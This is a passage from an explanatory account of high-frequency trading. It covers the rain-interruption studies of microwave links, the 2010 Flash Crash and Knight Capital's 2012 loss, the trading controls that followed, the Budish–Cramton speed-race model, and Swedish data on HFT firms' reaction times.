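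The evidence that the upgrade caused these changes is moderate. The firms that paid for it were presumably those with the most to gain, and every large share got the new service at the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison. On 27 September the exchange also began to let traders change the price of an existing order instead of having to cancel it and send a new one. That would have made it easier to keep quotes up to date, whatever the speed of a trader's connection. The study covers trading conditions but not how much the fastest firms earned.

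### When it rained in Ohio

Rain and snow scatter microwaves, so when a storm crossed the route between Chicago and New Jersey, firms with microwave links switched automatically to fibre, which other firms already used. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020; working paper 2016) used these interruptions to measure how the fastest firms' lead affected everyone else.

The weather makes a good experiment because it removed the microwave firms' speed advantage at times no trader chose, and the advantage returned when the weather cleared. In 2011 and 2012 only a small group of firms had microwave access, because the airwaves were congested and the regulator limited the number of licences. Shkilko and Sokolov collected 15-minute rainfall readings from 83 weather stations along the route and compared them with trading in 100 funds, about half of which track US share indices.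 Heavy rain or snow affected about a tenth of the 15-minute periods and lasted 49 minutes on average.

During bad weather, prices in New Jersey reacted to Chicago two milliseconds later, exactly the difference in transmission time between microwave and fibre. Without the fastest firms' lead, adverse selection fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%. The savings were small in money. The average fund in the working paper cost $72 a share, and an investor paid about 1.9 cents to buy a share and sell it again. Cutting that cost by 5.2% would save about 14 cents on $10,000 worth of shares. But in clear weather, the fastest firms' lead imposed a cost of roughly that size on everyone who traded.

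Trading costs fell by more than the drop in adverse selection can explain. Shkilko and Sokolov think some market makers had been holding back and quoted better prices when they no longer feared the microwave firms. The minimum price increment, or tick, also mattered. In funds whose spread was already one cent, a fast firm couldn't offer a better price, so its main way to use news from Chicago was to trade against someone else's quote. Adverse selection fell most in those funds when it rained. Their spreads had little room to narrow, so the improvement came as more shares available at the best price.

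Bad weather might also affect trading by making traders gloomy or slow. Shkilko and Sokolov therefore looked at periods when it was raining in Ohio but dry at both ends of the route, and found the same effects. Rain in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the towers, made no difference. Trading costs for the futures in Chicago also did not change during storms, which makes sense if the news was travelling away from Chicago.

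Faster connections were associated with lower trading costs in Stockholm but higher ones in New Jersey. Shkilko and Sokolov suggest that in Stockholm the speed went mainly to market makers, who used it to protect their quotes, while the microwave firms mainly used theirs to trade against other people's quotes. Access also differed, since any firm could pay for Stockholm's fastest connection. Where the two studies disagree about cause, the rain provides stronger evidence because it interrupted the microwave firms' lead many times, at moments nobody chose.

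### Microwave for everyone

Until the winter of 2012 to 2013, one microwave company rented capacity on its network to a few traders. That winter it began transmitting the latest prices itself and selling them at both ends of the network to anyone who subscribed, for what Shkilko and Sokolov call a nominal fee. Their slides, *Every cloud has a silver lining* (2017), name the company as McKay Brothers and the service as Quincy Data. The company expected to earn more from many customers than from a few, and competitors soon copied it.

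Adverse selection, trading costs and volatility were lower in February to April 2013 than in September to November 2012, and investors traded more. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rain, because all the funds got cheap microwave data at once and other things may have changed that winter.

The industry saw the result as a vindication. In *Raining on Their Parade*, Bill Harts (2016) of the Modern Markets Initiative, a group that promotes HFT, replied to critics who had concluded that slower trading must be better. He argued that the market had passed through three phases, with its quality declining when a few firms got microwave links and then recovering, "rain or shine", once access was wide. He read the study as a case for giving everyone fast tools.

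Harts is right that the study doesn't show that slow markets are better than fast ones. Costs fell both when rain forced everyone onto fibre and when cheap subscriptions gave everyone microwave access. But the working paper's data can't show that quality was "restored", because they begin in January 2011, when at least one network was probably already running. In arguing this, Harts also concedes the critics' main point, that investors paid more while a few firms were ahead. Investors stopped paying more when a vendor found it profitable to sell microwave access to everybody, which the firms that were ahead had no reason to do.

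Storms still interrupted the microwave links in 2013 and 2014, after the subscriptions arrived, but Shkilko and Sokolov no longer found any effect on adverse selection, trading costs or volatility. If two milliseconds had been useful to investors in themselves, trading costs should have risen whenever a storm slowed everyone down. The result is not conclusive, because some firms were moving to more reliable laser links and a storm may not have slowed all firms equally. Still, it is the closest thing to a direct test of whether absolute speed benefited investors on this route, and it showed no measurable benefit.

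## Crashes at machine speed and the controls that followed, 2010 to 2014

On 6 May 2010, three months before the Spread Networks cable opened, US share indices that were already down more than 4% for the day fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The fullest account of this Flash Crash is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, it came out on 30 September, almost five months after the roughly half an hour of trading it explains.

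### Thirty-six minutes in May

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made one other sale of this size in the preceding year. For that sale, it combined manual orders with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole sale this time.

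Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. HFT firms bought some of the contracts, held them briefly and sold them on, often to other HFT firms. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling program counted these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $57 million. That was less than 1% of the morning's level, and the program still had about $2.2 billion of contracts to sell.

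At that moment the CME's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. These sales can push the price down further and trigger more stop orders. The safeguard paused trading if such a chain was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, a little over half a per cent. During the pause, traders could still send, change and cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning.

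Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise, although the program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the seller stopping. The pause probably gave buyers time to return, but this is a single case, and nobody can know whether they were about to return anyway.

The halt in Chicago did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling. Many trading firms' programs stopped automatically after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms came back quickly and others stayed out. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but it left some shares with almost no real offers to buy. Incoming sell orders then hit stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a cent that market makers posted only to meet their duty to quote.

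Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many of these trades were for private investors. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the trades that met the 60% threshold, so an investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not.

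### What the fast firms did and did not cause

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using codes that identified the buying and selling accounts. From more than 15,000 accounts, it selects those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. It calls the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. The 16 accounts did 34% of all trading in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

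These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them during the four days. The mutual fund company was selling almost 19 times as many. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Traders who could hold bigger positions bought most of the excess, probably because they were selling the matching shares in New York at the same time.

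Kirilenko and colleagues compared the 16 accounts' buying and selling with price changes, second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three days before. On ordinary days these accounts tended to buy just before the price rose, which fits the sniping of stale quotes. The slower market makers usually bought as the price fell, but their pattern changed during the crash.

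This is good evidence that HFT firms didn't cause the crash by suddenly changing how they traded, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. Shortly before the halt, as the price fell further, the 16 accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. The slower market makers held theirs until after the halt. The fast accounts normally resold within seconds, which did no damage on most days because somebody else was there to buy.

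The data include only completed trades, so a firm that cancelled all its offers and waited would not appear in them. This gap is important because the disappearance of offers was a large part of what went wrong.

The mutual fund company's order was probably not the only cause either. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with repeatedly placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

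### Knight Capital loses $460 million in 45 minutes

The Flash Crash arose from the trading of many firms, but on 1 August 2012 Knight Capital severely damaged itself because one technician had missed one computer. Knight was a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes what happened.

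Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If the feature were switched on after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

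In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new NYSE scheme for private investors' orders. The programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old feature they intended to delete. Over several days from 27 July, Knight installed the new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to the eighth. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

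On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the same orders switched on Power Peg. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for every second the fault lasted.

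From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building on their monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed $2 million within the first second.

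The technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. The old software was still on those servers, so they too began sending orders without stopping.

Knight had people watching, and they had 45 minutes to act, so slow human reactions do not explain the size of the loss. The firm had no automatic limit on the router and no instructions about when to disconnect it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

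Knight's share price fell by about three quarters in two days. Within a week a group of investors rescued the company with $400 million, in return for most of its shares. In July 2013 Knight merged with GETCO, an HFT firm that had taken part in the rescue. That October Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as the first case under its market access rule.

### Twelve minutes in US government bonds

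Governments and banks around the world treat US Treasury bonds as the safest investment. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then climbed back. The fall corresponds to a price rise of roughly $1.40 on a $100 bond, which is a big move for this market, and there was no major news in those minutes.

Five US agencies published a joint report on the episode in July 2015. They found no order like the mutual fund company's and no fault like Knight's. Automated trading firms did more than half of the trading in those minutes, and trading continued throughout. As in 2010, the number of offers in the order book had fallen sharply beforehand. The causes are still unclear, so the episode is weak evidence for any particular control.

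### Limits in place of approvals

Regulators and exchanges had people set limits in advance, computers enforce them, and people decide what to do after a limit stopped trading. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second, and nobody seriously proposed going back to having people approve each one.

| Control | What sets it off | What happens automatically | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
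| Check before each order | an order or a firm's total exposure exceeds a limit | the broker's system blocks the order | the limits, and whether to raise them |
| Pause in one share (2010) | the price moves more than 10% in five minutes | trading stops for five minutes | the percentage, and what to offer when trading resumes |
| Price band (from 2013) | the best offer reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds | trading stops for five minutes | the width of the band, and what to offer when trading resumes |
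| Kill switch | a firm's exposure exceeds a limit, or a person presses the switch | the system cancels the firm's orders and refuses new ones | when to press it, and when to reconnect |

The SEC adopted the first of these controls, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block mistaken orders and orders that would put the broker or a customer over a preset limit. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

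Before the rule, some brokers let HFT firms send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any check, because checking took time. Microseconds decided who traded first, so a firm whose orders were checked would have lost to one that skipped the checks. A rule that slows every firm by a similar amount leaves their order of finish mostly unchanged, so it removes most of the disadvantage of checking.

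In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" to pause trading. Less than two weeks after the crash, exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body proposed the five-minute pause for shares in the S&P 500. The chairman of the SEC said the pause would give markets a chance to attract more offers.

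That pause started only after trades had taken place at bad prices. In April 2013 exchanges began replacing it with price bands, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. An order to sell at a cent, which would have gone through in 2010, now has to wait.

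Kill switches became common after Knight. Several US exchanges offered brokers a limit on total exposure and would shut out any broker that exceeded it. The European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function since January 2018. The CFTC proposed detailed rules of this kind for futures in 2015, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles instead.

### What the controls catch and what they miss

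The effectiveness of these controls is hard to measure, since blocked orders rarely make the news. Knight had been subject to Rule 15c3-5 for about a year when it failed. In its reviews before and after the rule took effect, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It never asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this was not what the rule required.

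Controls worked better, though not fully, in London in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the other $189 billion through to a trading program. The program had sold $1.4 billion when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. The controls and the cancellation together stopped more than 99% of the order, but several European share indices fell briefly after the sales.

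Checks at a single firm would not have prevented the Flash Crash. The mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, and the HFT firms were all trading within their usual limits. A limit on how fast the mutual fund company's program could sell would have helped, but the company would have had to see the need for it.

Price bands limit extreme prices but not extreme positions. Knight's trades helped to move 75 of the 154 stocks by more than 5%, and 37 of those by more than 10%. In the remaining stocks, roughly half of the total, Knight could build an unwanted position while the price stayed within a range that today's bands would allow.

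Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower, the bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, most of them in funds. Market makers value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. With some of those shares paused, they could not be sure of the value and quoted less, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The five-second pause in Chicago had worked in a much easier case, a single contract in a single market.

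A kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought. It also withdraws the firm's quotes, and many of the buyers disappeared on 6 May through withdrawals of this kind. Someone also has to be willing to press it, knowing that a false alarm will lose the firm a morning's business.

### Who pays for a mistake

Most of the money Knight lost went to the traders on the other side, such as those who sold to its router at too high a price. Some investors got worse prices, but exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks and left Knight to bear the losses on the rest. Its owners lost almost 40 times as much as the SEC's penalty, and the company lost its independence within a year, so any rival could see what it might lose by skipping a second check.

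That kind of punishment works, but it can come late. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when, on Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using data from a weekend test. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its others could send mistaken orders. Ten months later one of them did, and the loss was so large that Knight did not survive as an independent company.

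Losses in the Flash Crash fell on people who had made no technical mistake, such as private investors whose stop orders sold $40 shares at $17. The firms that had switched off their programs paid nothing for the resulting shortage of buyers. A firm that kept buying would have risked further losses, while everyone would have benefited from the steadier prices. Competition therefore favoured leaving early. The NYSE specialists' duty to keep buying no longer covered much of the market, and the E-mini had never had market makers with such a duty.

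In November 2010 the SEC restored a little of that duty by banning stub quotes, so market makers in shares had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the market price. They could still quote as few as 100 shares at those prices, which would not have supported a falling market for long.

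## Why the race does not end: the theory of 2013 to 2015

Trading firms competing on the route between Chicago and New Jersey cut transmission time by about three milliseconds in two years and kept paying for faster links, even though competitors normally enter a business until its easy profits are gone. The best-known explanation is in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, which Cramton and colleagues first circulated in July 2013 and published in 2015. They argue that under the rules of a limit order book, every piece of public news creates a new profit for whichever firm's message arrives first, however fast all the firms already are.

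### A market without secrets

Cramton and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market that should have no spread. It contains one share and one public signal of its value. The index fund and the Chicago futures price are a similar pair, but in the model the signal matches the share's value perfectly, and a firm can always exchange the share for that value at no cost. Investors arrive at random. Each wants to buy or sell one share immediately and knows nothing that others don't. Trading firms are always present and want only to buy below the share's value or sell above it.

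Market makers normally need a spread because the shares they hold may lose value or because a customer may know more than they do. The model excludes both risks, so competing firms would undercut each other until the spread fell to zero.

But the signal sometimes jumps. Suppose that N firms have equally fast equipment and one of them has posted the quotes. When the signal jumps, that firm tries to cancel and the others try to trade at the old price. All N messages arrive at the same time, so the winner is random. With ten firms, the one that posted the quotes cancels in time after only one jump in ten. Budish (2016) stresses in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* that this firm races alone against the other nine, even though its equipment is just as fast.

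### What sets the spread

Any of the firms could post the quotes or snipe at somebody else's. If one activity paid better, firms would switch to it, so in equilibrium both must pay the same. That condition determines the spread, and writing it down takes four quantities:

- s is the spread, so the quoting firm earns s/2 from each investor
- λ_invest is the number of investors who trade per minute
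- λ_public is the number of jumps in the public signal per minute
- L(s/2) is the average loss per jump when a sniper reaches the stale quote first

The loss is the size of the jump minus half the spread, because the quote was already half a spread away from the old value. A jump smaller than half the spread causes no loss, because nobody can profit by trading against the quote.

The quoting firm collects from investors and loses the race N − 1 times out of N, so its income per minute is

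λ_invest · s/2 − λ_public · L(s/2) · (N − 1)/N

A sniper wins one race in N, so its income per minute is

λ_public · L(s/2) · 1/N

Setting the two equal and moving the losses to one side gives

λ_invest · s/2 = λ_public · L(s/2)

The left side is everything investors pay, and the right side is the value of every stale quote, including those the quoting firm cancels in time. Investors pay for those too because a firm that posts quotes gives up the chance to snipe at another firm's, and it will quote only if doing so makes up for the lost income.

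The result does not depend on the number of firms, because two effects cancel exactly. With more rivals, the quoting firm loses the race more often, but it also gives up less by not sniping, since each sniper wins less often.

### A minute of trading

Suppose that 100 investors trade every minute, and the signal jumps ten times a minute, by one cent each time. The loss on a stale quote is then 1 − s/2 cents, and the balance becomes

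100 · s/2 = 10 · (1 − s/2)

Half the spread is therefore 10/110 of a cent, or about 0.09 cents. An investor who bought 100 shares would pay about nine cents for the service. Investors together pay about 9.1 cents a minute, which is the prize the firms compete for. The model has no tick, so the spread can be narrower than a one-cent tick would allow.

Now suppose that fast equipment costs each firm one cent a minute, and that a firm without it always arrives too late. If nine firms buy it, the one posting quotes collects 9.1 cents from investors, loses eight races out of nine, and keeps 1.01 cents. Each of the eight snipers also makes 1.01 cents, so all nine firms just cover their costs. A tenth firm would reduce everyone's income to 0.91 cents, less than the equipment costs, so it stays out. Together, the nine firms spend 9 of the 9.1 cents on speed.

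In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) says that the prize equals both the firms' spending on speed and the cost to investors. In the model, market makers pass the whole cost of sniping on to investors.

People who want to trade large amounts pay the most. Suppose only 20 of the 100 investors want a second share. A firm that offers two shares loses on both when its quote goes stale, but only those 20 investors pay it for the second. The balance for the second share is 20 · s/2 = 10 · (1 − s/2), which makes half the spread a third of a cent, nearly four times as much as for the first. The risk of sniping therefore leads firms to offer fewer shares near the best price, as well as to charge a wider spread.

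### Faster equipment, same prize

The balance depends on the number of investors and the number and size of the jumps, but not on how quickly anybody responds. The prize therefore stays the same when everyone gets faster, as it did in the race for eight dollars. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Half the spread (cents) | Prize per minute (cents) | Firms that buy fast equipment |
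|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Everyone becomes ten times as fast, at the same price | 0.09 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Fast equipment costs half as much | 0.09 | 9.1 | 18 |
| News comes twice as often | 0.17 | 16.7 | 16 |
| Each jump is twice as large | 0.18 | 18.2 | 18 |
| Twice as many investors trade | 0.05 | 9.5 | 9 |

Halving the price of equipment does not reduce total spending, because twice as many firms buy it. More news greatly increases the profit from being fastest, which suggests that snipers earn most when markets are most volatile.

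The reward for getting ahead also does not shrink as the remaining delays get shorter. Once every firm has the same equipment, it earns each of them about what it costs. The first firm to install something even slightly faster then wins every race and collects the full 9.1 cents instead of 1.01, until its rivals catch up.

Profit disappears completely only if any firm can buy the same speed at the same price, which is a strong assumption. A firm with better engineers might pay half a cent a minute for equipment that costs others a cent. It would keep the difference for as long as its advantage lasted, and the industry would spend less than the prize. Investors would pay the same spread either way.

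### Why the firms cannot simply stop

A firm that buys speed harms the firms that already have it. Suppose five firms have paid for fast equipment and each earns 1.82 cents a minute before the cost of that equipment. If a sixth joins, each of the six earns 1.52 cents. The newcomer spends one cent a minute on equipment, so it gains about half a cent. All of its 1.52 cents comes from the other five, who lose 0.30 cents each. Its entry produces nothing new, but the industry spends an extra cent a minute.

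Economists call this a positional externality, a harm someone does to others by moving ahead of them in a ranking. Menkveld and Zoican (2014) repeat an industry joke about it in *Need for Speed?*. Two traders on safari meet a hungry lion, and one starts changing into running shoes. When the other tells him he will never outrun a lion, he replies that he only has to outrun his companion. If both had brought running shoes, the lion would still have caught one of them.

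Cramton and colleagues describe the firms' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each firm gains more by not holding back. In the example, the nine firms could agree to keep their old, free equipment. The table gives one firm's profit in cents per minute.

| | The other eight keep the old equipment | The other eight buy the new equipment |
|---|---|---|
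| This firm keeps the old equipment | 1.01 | 0 |
| This firm buys the new equipment | 8.09 | 0.01 |

The firm does better by buying, whatever the others do. If all nine firms reason this way, each ends up with almost nothing instead of the cent a minute it could have had.

A pact to stay slow would help the firms far more than their customers, though. The nine would still race to stale quotes with their old equipment, so investors would still pay 9.1 cents a minute, and the firms would keep the money instead of wasting it on faster equipment. The cost to investors comes from the way the exchange orders messages, which is why Cramton and colleagues wanted to change the exchange's matching rules.

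Paying for speed might still be worthwhile if it put useful information into prices sooner. The 2013 draft draws on a distinction the economist Jack Hirshleifer made in 1971. A trader who learns a fact slightly before it becomes public can profit from it, but society gains little if nobody would have used the fact in the meantime. Budish notes that a company reports its earnings about once every eight billion milliseconds, after the market has closed, so a three-millisecond lead can hardly matter to decisions outside the market.

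### Seven years of futures and fund prices

Cramton and colleagues used the exchanges' direct feeds to compare the prices of the E-mini future and the SPY fund from January 2005 to December 2011. The two prices move almost identically over a day, an hour or even a minute, but hardly seem related over a few milliseconds.

The next table gives the correlation between price changes on a typical day in 2011, as reported in Cramton and colleagues' 2013 draft. A correlation of 1 means that two prices always move together, and 0 means that their movements are unrelated. The last column is for the shares of two rival home-improvement chains.

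| Interval | E-mini and SPY | Home Depot and Lowe's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1 second | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 seconds | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 1 minute | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 10 minutes | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Cramton and colleagues concede that the breakdown is unsurprising given how exchanges work. Each security has its own order book, and no mechanism moves two books at the same instant. The distance from Chicago doesn't explain the breakdown. Allowing for the four milliseconds that light needs to cover that distance makes almost no difference, and the breakdown also occurs between Home Depot and Lowe's, which trade in the same place.

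The gap matters because someone can profit from it. Shortly after 1:51 p.m. Chicago time on 9 August 2011, the future jumped by about 2.5 index points while the fund did not move. One SPY share represents a tenth of the index, so the fund was briefly about 25 cents too cheap. Anyone who bought it and sold the future made money without knowing anything about the companies in the index.

Most gaps were much smaller. The typical profit was about 0.08 index points, or 0.8 cents per SPY share, and it barely changed over the seven years. But the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, so a trader who was comfortably fast in 2005 would have missed the typical opportunity in 2011. The number of opportunities rose and fell almost entirely with market volatility, which fits the model's prediction that more frequent news creates more opportunities.

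The draft counts about a thousand opportunities a day, worth on the order of $75 million a year, or roughly $300 each. Laughlin and his co-authors assumed a profit of 2.5 cents a share, and their estimate implies an annual total about three times as large. Both figures are rough, but the lower one is based on actual gaps between the two prices.

Profit per opportunity stayed steady while reactions became more than ten times as fast, which is strong evidence against the usual idea that competition gradually removes such profits. Part of the steadiness may come from the fixed steps in which prices move, 0.25 index points for the future and 0.10 for the fund. When one price has moved by a step and the other has not, the gap will be about the same size in any year.

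The futures data also do not test the model's claims that market makers pass the cost of the prize on to investors in wider spreads and that firms spend the whole prize on speed. They show only that the prize existed and lasted. To test the other two claims, economists would need records of failed orders and of the firms' own profits.

This pair of securities was a small part of the total prize. There are similar pairs in government bonds, currencies, gold and oil, and the same share often trades on a dozen exchanges, whose prices can differ for a moment. Firms also race to respond to announcements and to be first in the queue after a price moves by a tick. The 2013 draft put the combined prize in the billions of dollars a year, but this was a rough extrapolation from a single pair.

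### A race with some benefits

Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015), in *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, reached a similar conclusion about overspending, but in their model speed also has a benefit. When a share trades in many places, an investor has to search for a good price, and may give up or settle for a poor one. A fast connection makes the search easier, so more people who would gain from a trade make one. It also lets its owner see market information before slower traders do, which exposes the slower traders to more losses.

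An institution deciding whether to buy the fast connection counts its own benefit but ignores the slow traders' losses, so institutions invest too much. The right amount of investment is still more than zero, so Biais and colleagues do not favour a ban. They consider it better to let fast traders into some markets and keep them out of others, and better still to have a single market with a tax on investment in fast technology. The tax would charge each buyer for the harm to others.

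In the market that Cramton and colleagues describe, the same tax would do less. Suppose the government charged a tax of one cent a minute on equipment that already costs one cent a minute. Only four firms could cover their costs, so less money would go into equipment and the treasury would collect some of the prize. But the number of firms has no effect on the spread, so investors would still pay 9.1 cents a minute. Biais and colleagues assume that fast traders see information before others do, so fewer fast traders means less harm, whereas Cramton and colleagues assume that all the fast firms see the news at once, and under the exchange's rules one of them wins however many there are.

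### When a faster market maker helps

Other economists of the period reached more favourable conclusions by starting from a market of slow traders. In such a market, a seller might post an offer an hour before a buyer arrives. If good news comes in between, the seller may sell the shares too cheaply. To guard against this, the seller asks a higher price from the start, and some trades that would have suited both sides never happen.

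In a 2011 model by Boyan Jovanovic and Albert Menkveld, a fast middleman can deal with the seller early and keep its own offer up to date until the buyer appears. Calibrating the model to trading data gave a slight overall gain. But trade can shrink if only the middlemen can follow the news, because sellers then have reason to suspect that anyone willing to buy from them knows the price is too low.

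In Peter Hoffmann's 2013 model, fast traders can likewise withdraw a quote before it goes stale. This lets them offer better prices, and more trades take place. According to Menkveld and Zoican, however, speed also shifts bargaining power from slow traders to fast ones, who capture the whole gain. So even in models where speed makes trading more efficient, ordinary investors are not necessarily better off.

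These results differ from those of Cramton and colleagues mainly because of who has the speed and what else they could do with it. We can return to the example with 100 investors and ten one-cent jumps a minute, now assuming that market makers cannot snipe, because of a rule or because they specialise, and ignoring the cost of their equipment.

| Market makers' position in the race | Half the spread (cents) |
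|---|---|
| They always lose to snipers | 0.09 |
| They win half the races | 0.05 |
| They always cancel in time | 0 |
| They win some races, but could earn as much by sniping | 0.09 |

When market makers can only defend themselves, each improvement in their chances of winning the race narrows the spread. In the last row, the case Cramton and colleagues studied, a better chance does not help investors, because a firm's speed is worth as much for attacking other firms' quotes as for protecting its own. A market maker that could snipe instead needs the same 0.09 cents as one that loses every race.

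Actual firms lie somewhere between these cases. Menkveld and Zoican cite evidence from Stockholm and Chicago that many HFT firms specialise in either posting quotes or taking them, which makes the last row too pessimistic as a description of the typical market maker. But in their own model, a faster exchange leads market makers to widen the spread because more of their trades are with snipers. The snipers, whom they call bandits after the Nasdaq day traders of the 1990s, are as fast as the market makers, and investors arrive no more often when the exchange speeds up. Snipers therefore get more chances to act before an investor takes a quote.

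They tested this on an upgrade at the Nordic exchanges in February 2010, which cut the exchange's delay from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25 and introduced colocation. Fast market makers' losses to adverse selection rose from 0.39 to 2.50 basis points, or from 39 cents to $2.50 on a $10,000 trade, and their spreads widened by 32%. The 2012 upgrade in Stockholm was accompanied by narrower spreads, although the 2010 upgrade had involved the same exchange and some of the same shares. Plausibly, snipers gained more speed than market makers in 2010 and market makers gained more in 2012, but both upgrades reached every share at once, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot establish this.

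The models also start from different markets. Hoffmann, like Jovanovic and Menkveld, starts with people or institutions who cannot update their offers and examines what happens when someone arrives who can. Cramton and colleagues start with firms that are all automated already. Budish sums up his position as "IT Good, Speed Race Bad" and says his results do not imply that HFT has on balance been bad for investors. Menkveld and Zoican agree that automating a market usually makes trading cheaper, and that speeding up an automated market does not necessarily do so.

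It is harder to compare the total gains from automation with the total losses from the speed race. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021), which contrasts the two groups of models, considers it impossible to calculate the full effect on society and instead looks at studies of narrower questions, such as how quickly prices reflect news. A full calculation would have to include trades that never happened because the spread was too wide, and no exchange keeps a record of those.

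## Who won and how much: Stockholm 2010 to 2014 and London 2015

Cramton and colleagues could tell from price records that stale quotes were worth money, but not who collected it or who had tried and failed. Two regulators gave economists better records. The Swedish regulator had trade reports that named the buyer and the seller, so economists could work out what each HFT firm earned. The UK regulator obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including those from traders who arrived too late. Neither set is complete, because the Swedish records leave out failed orders and the London ones cover a single exchange, but economists can use the two together to test much of what the theory predicts.

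### Sixteen firms and their reaction times

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) tracked 16 HFT firms' trading in 25 of Sweden's largest shares from January 2010 to December 2014. All 16 had identified themselves as fast traders, on their websites or by joining a lobby group for such firms, and none had its headquarters in Sweden. The records covered every exchange and private venue, so a firm that bought in London and sold in Stockholm did not appear to be losing money. For each day, the economists subtracted what a firm paid for shares from what it received for them, and valued any remaining position at the closing price.

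The records don't show when a firm learned a piece of news, so Baron and colleagues timed its reaction to an event they could see. When another trader accepts a firm's standing offer, the exchange notifies the firm, which may then accept someone else's offer for the same stock. They collected every case in which the firm's second trade followed within one second on the same exchange. For each firm in each month, they took the reaction time that only one case in a thousand beat. For a firm with 10,000 cases in a month, that is roughly its tenth-fastest reaction. Using this measure instead of the fastest reaction keeps a single faulty timestamp from deciding a firm's rank.

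By this measure, the fastest firm reacted in about 62 microseconds in 2010 and about 10 in 2014. The five fastest averaged more than 1,280 microseconds in 2010 but had almost caught up with the leader by 2014. These times include the exchange's processing, which partly explains why they are longer than the five microseconds that the fastest programs needed in 2011.

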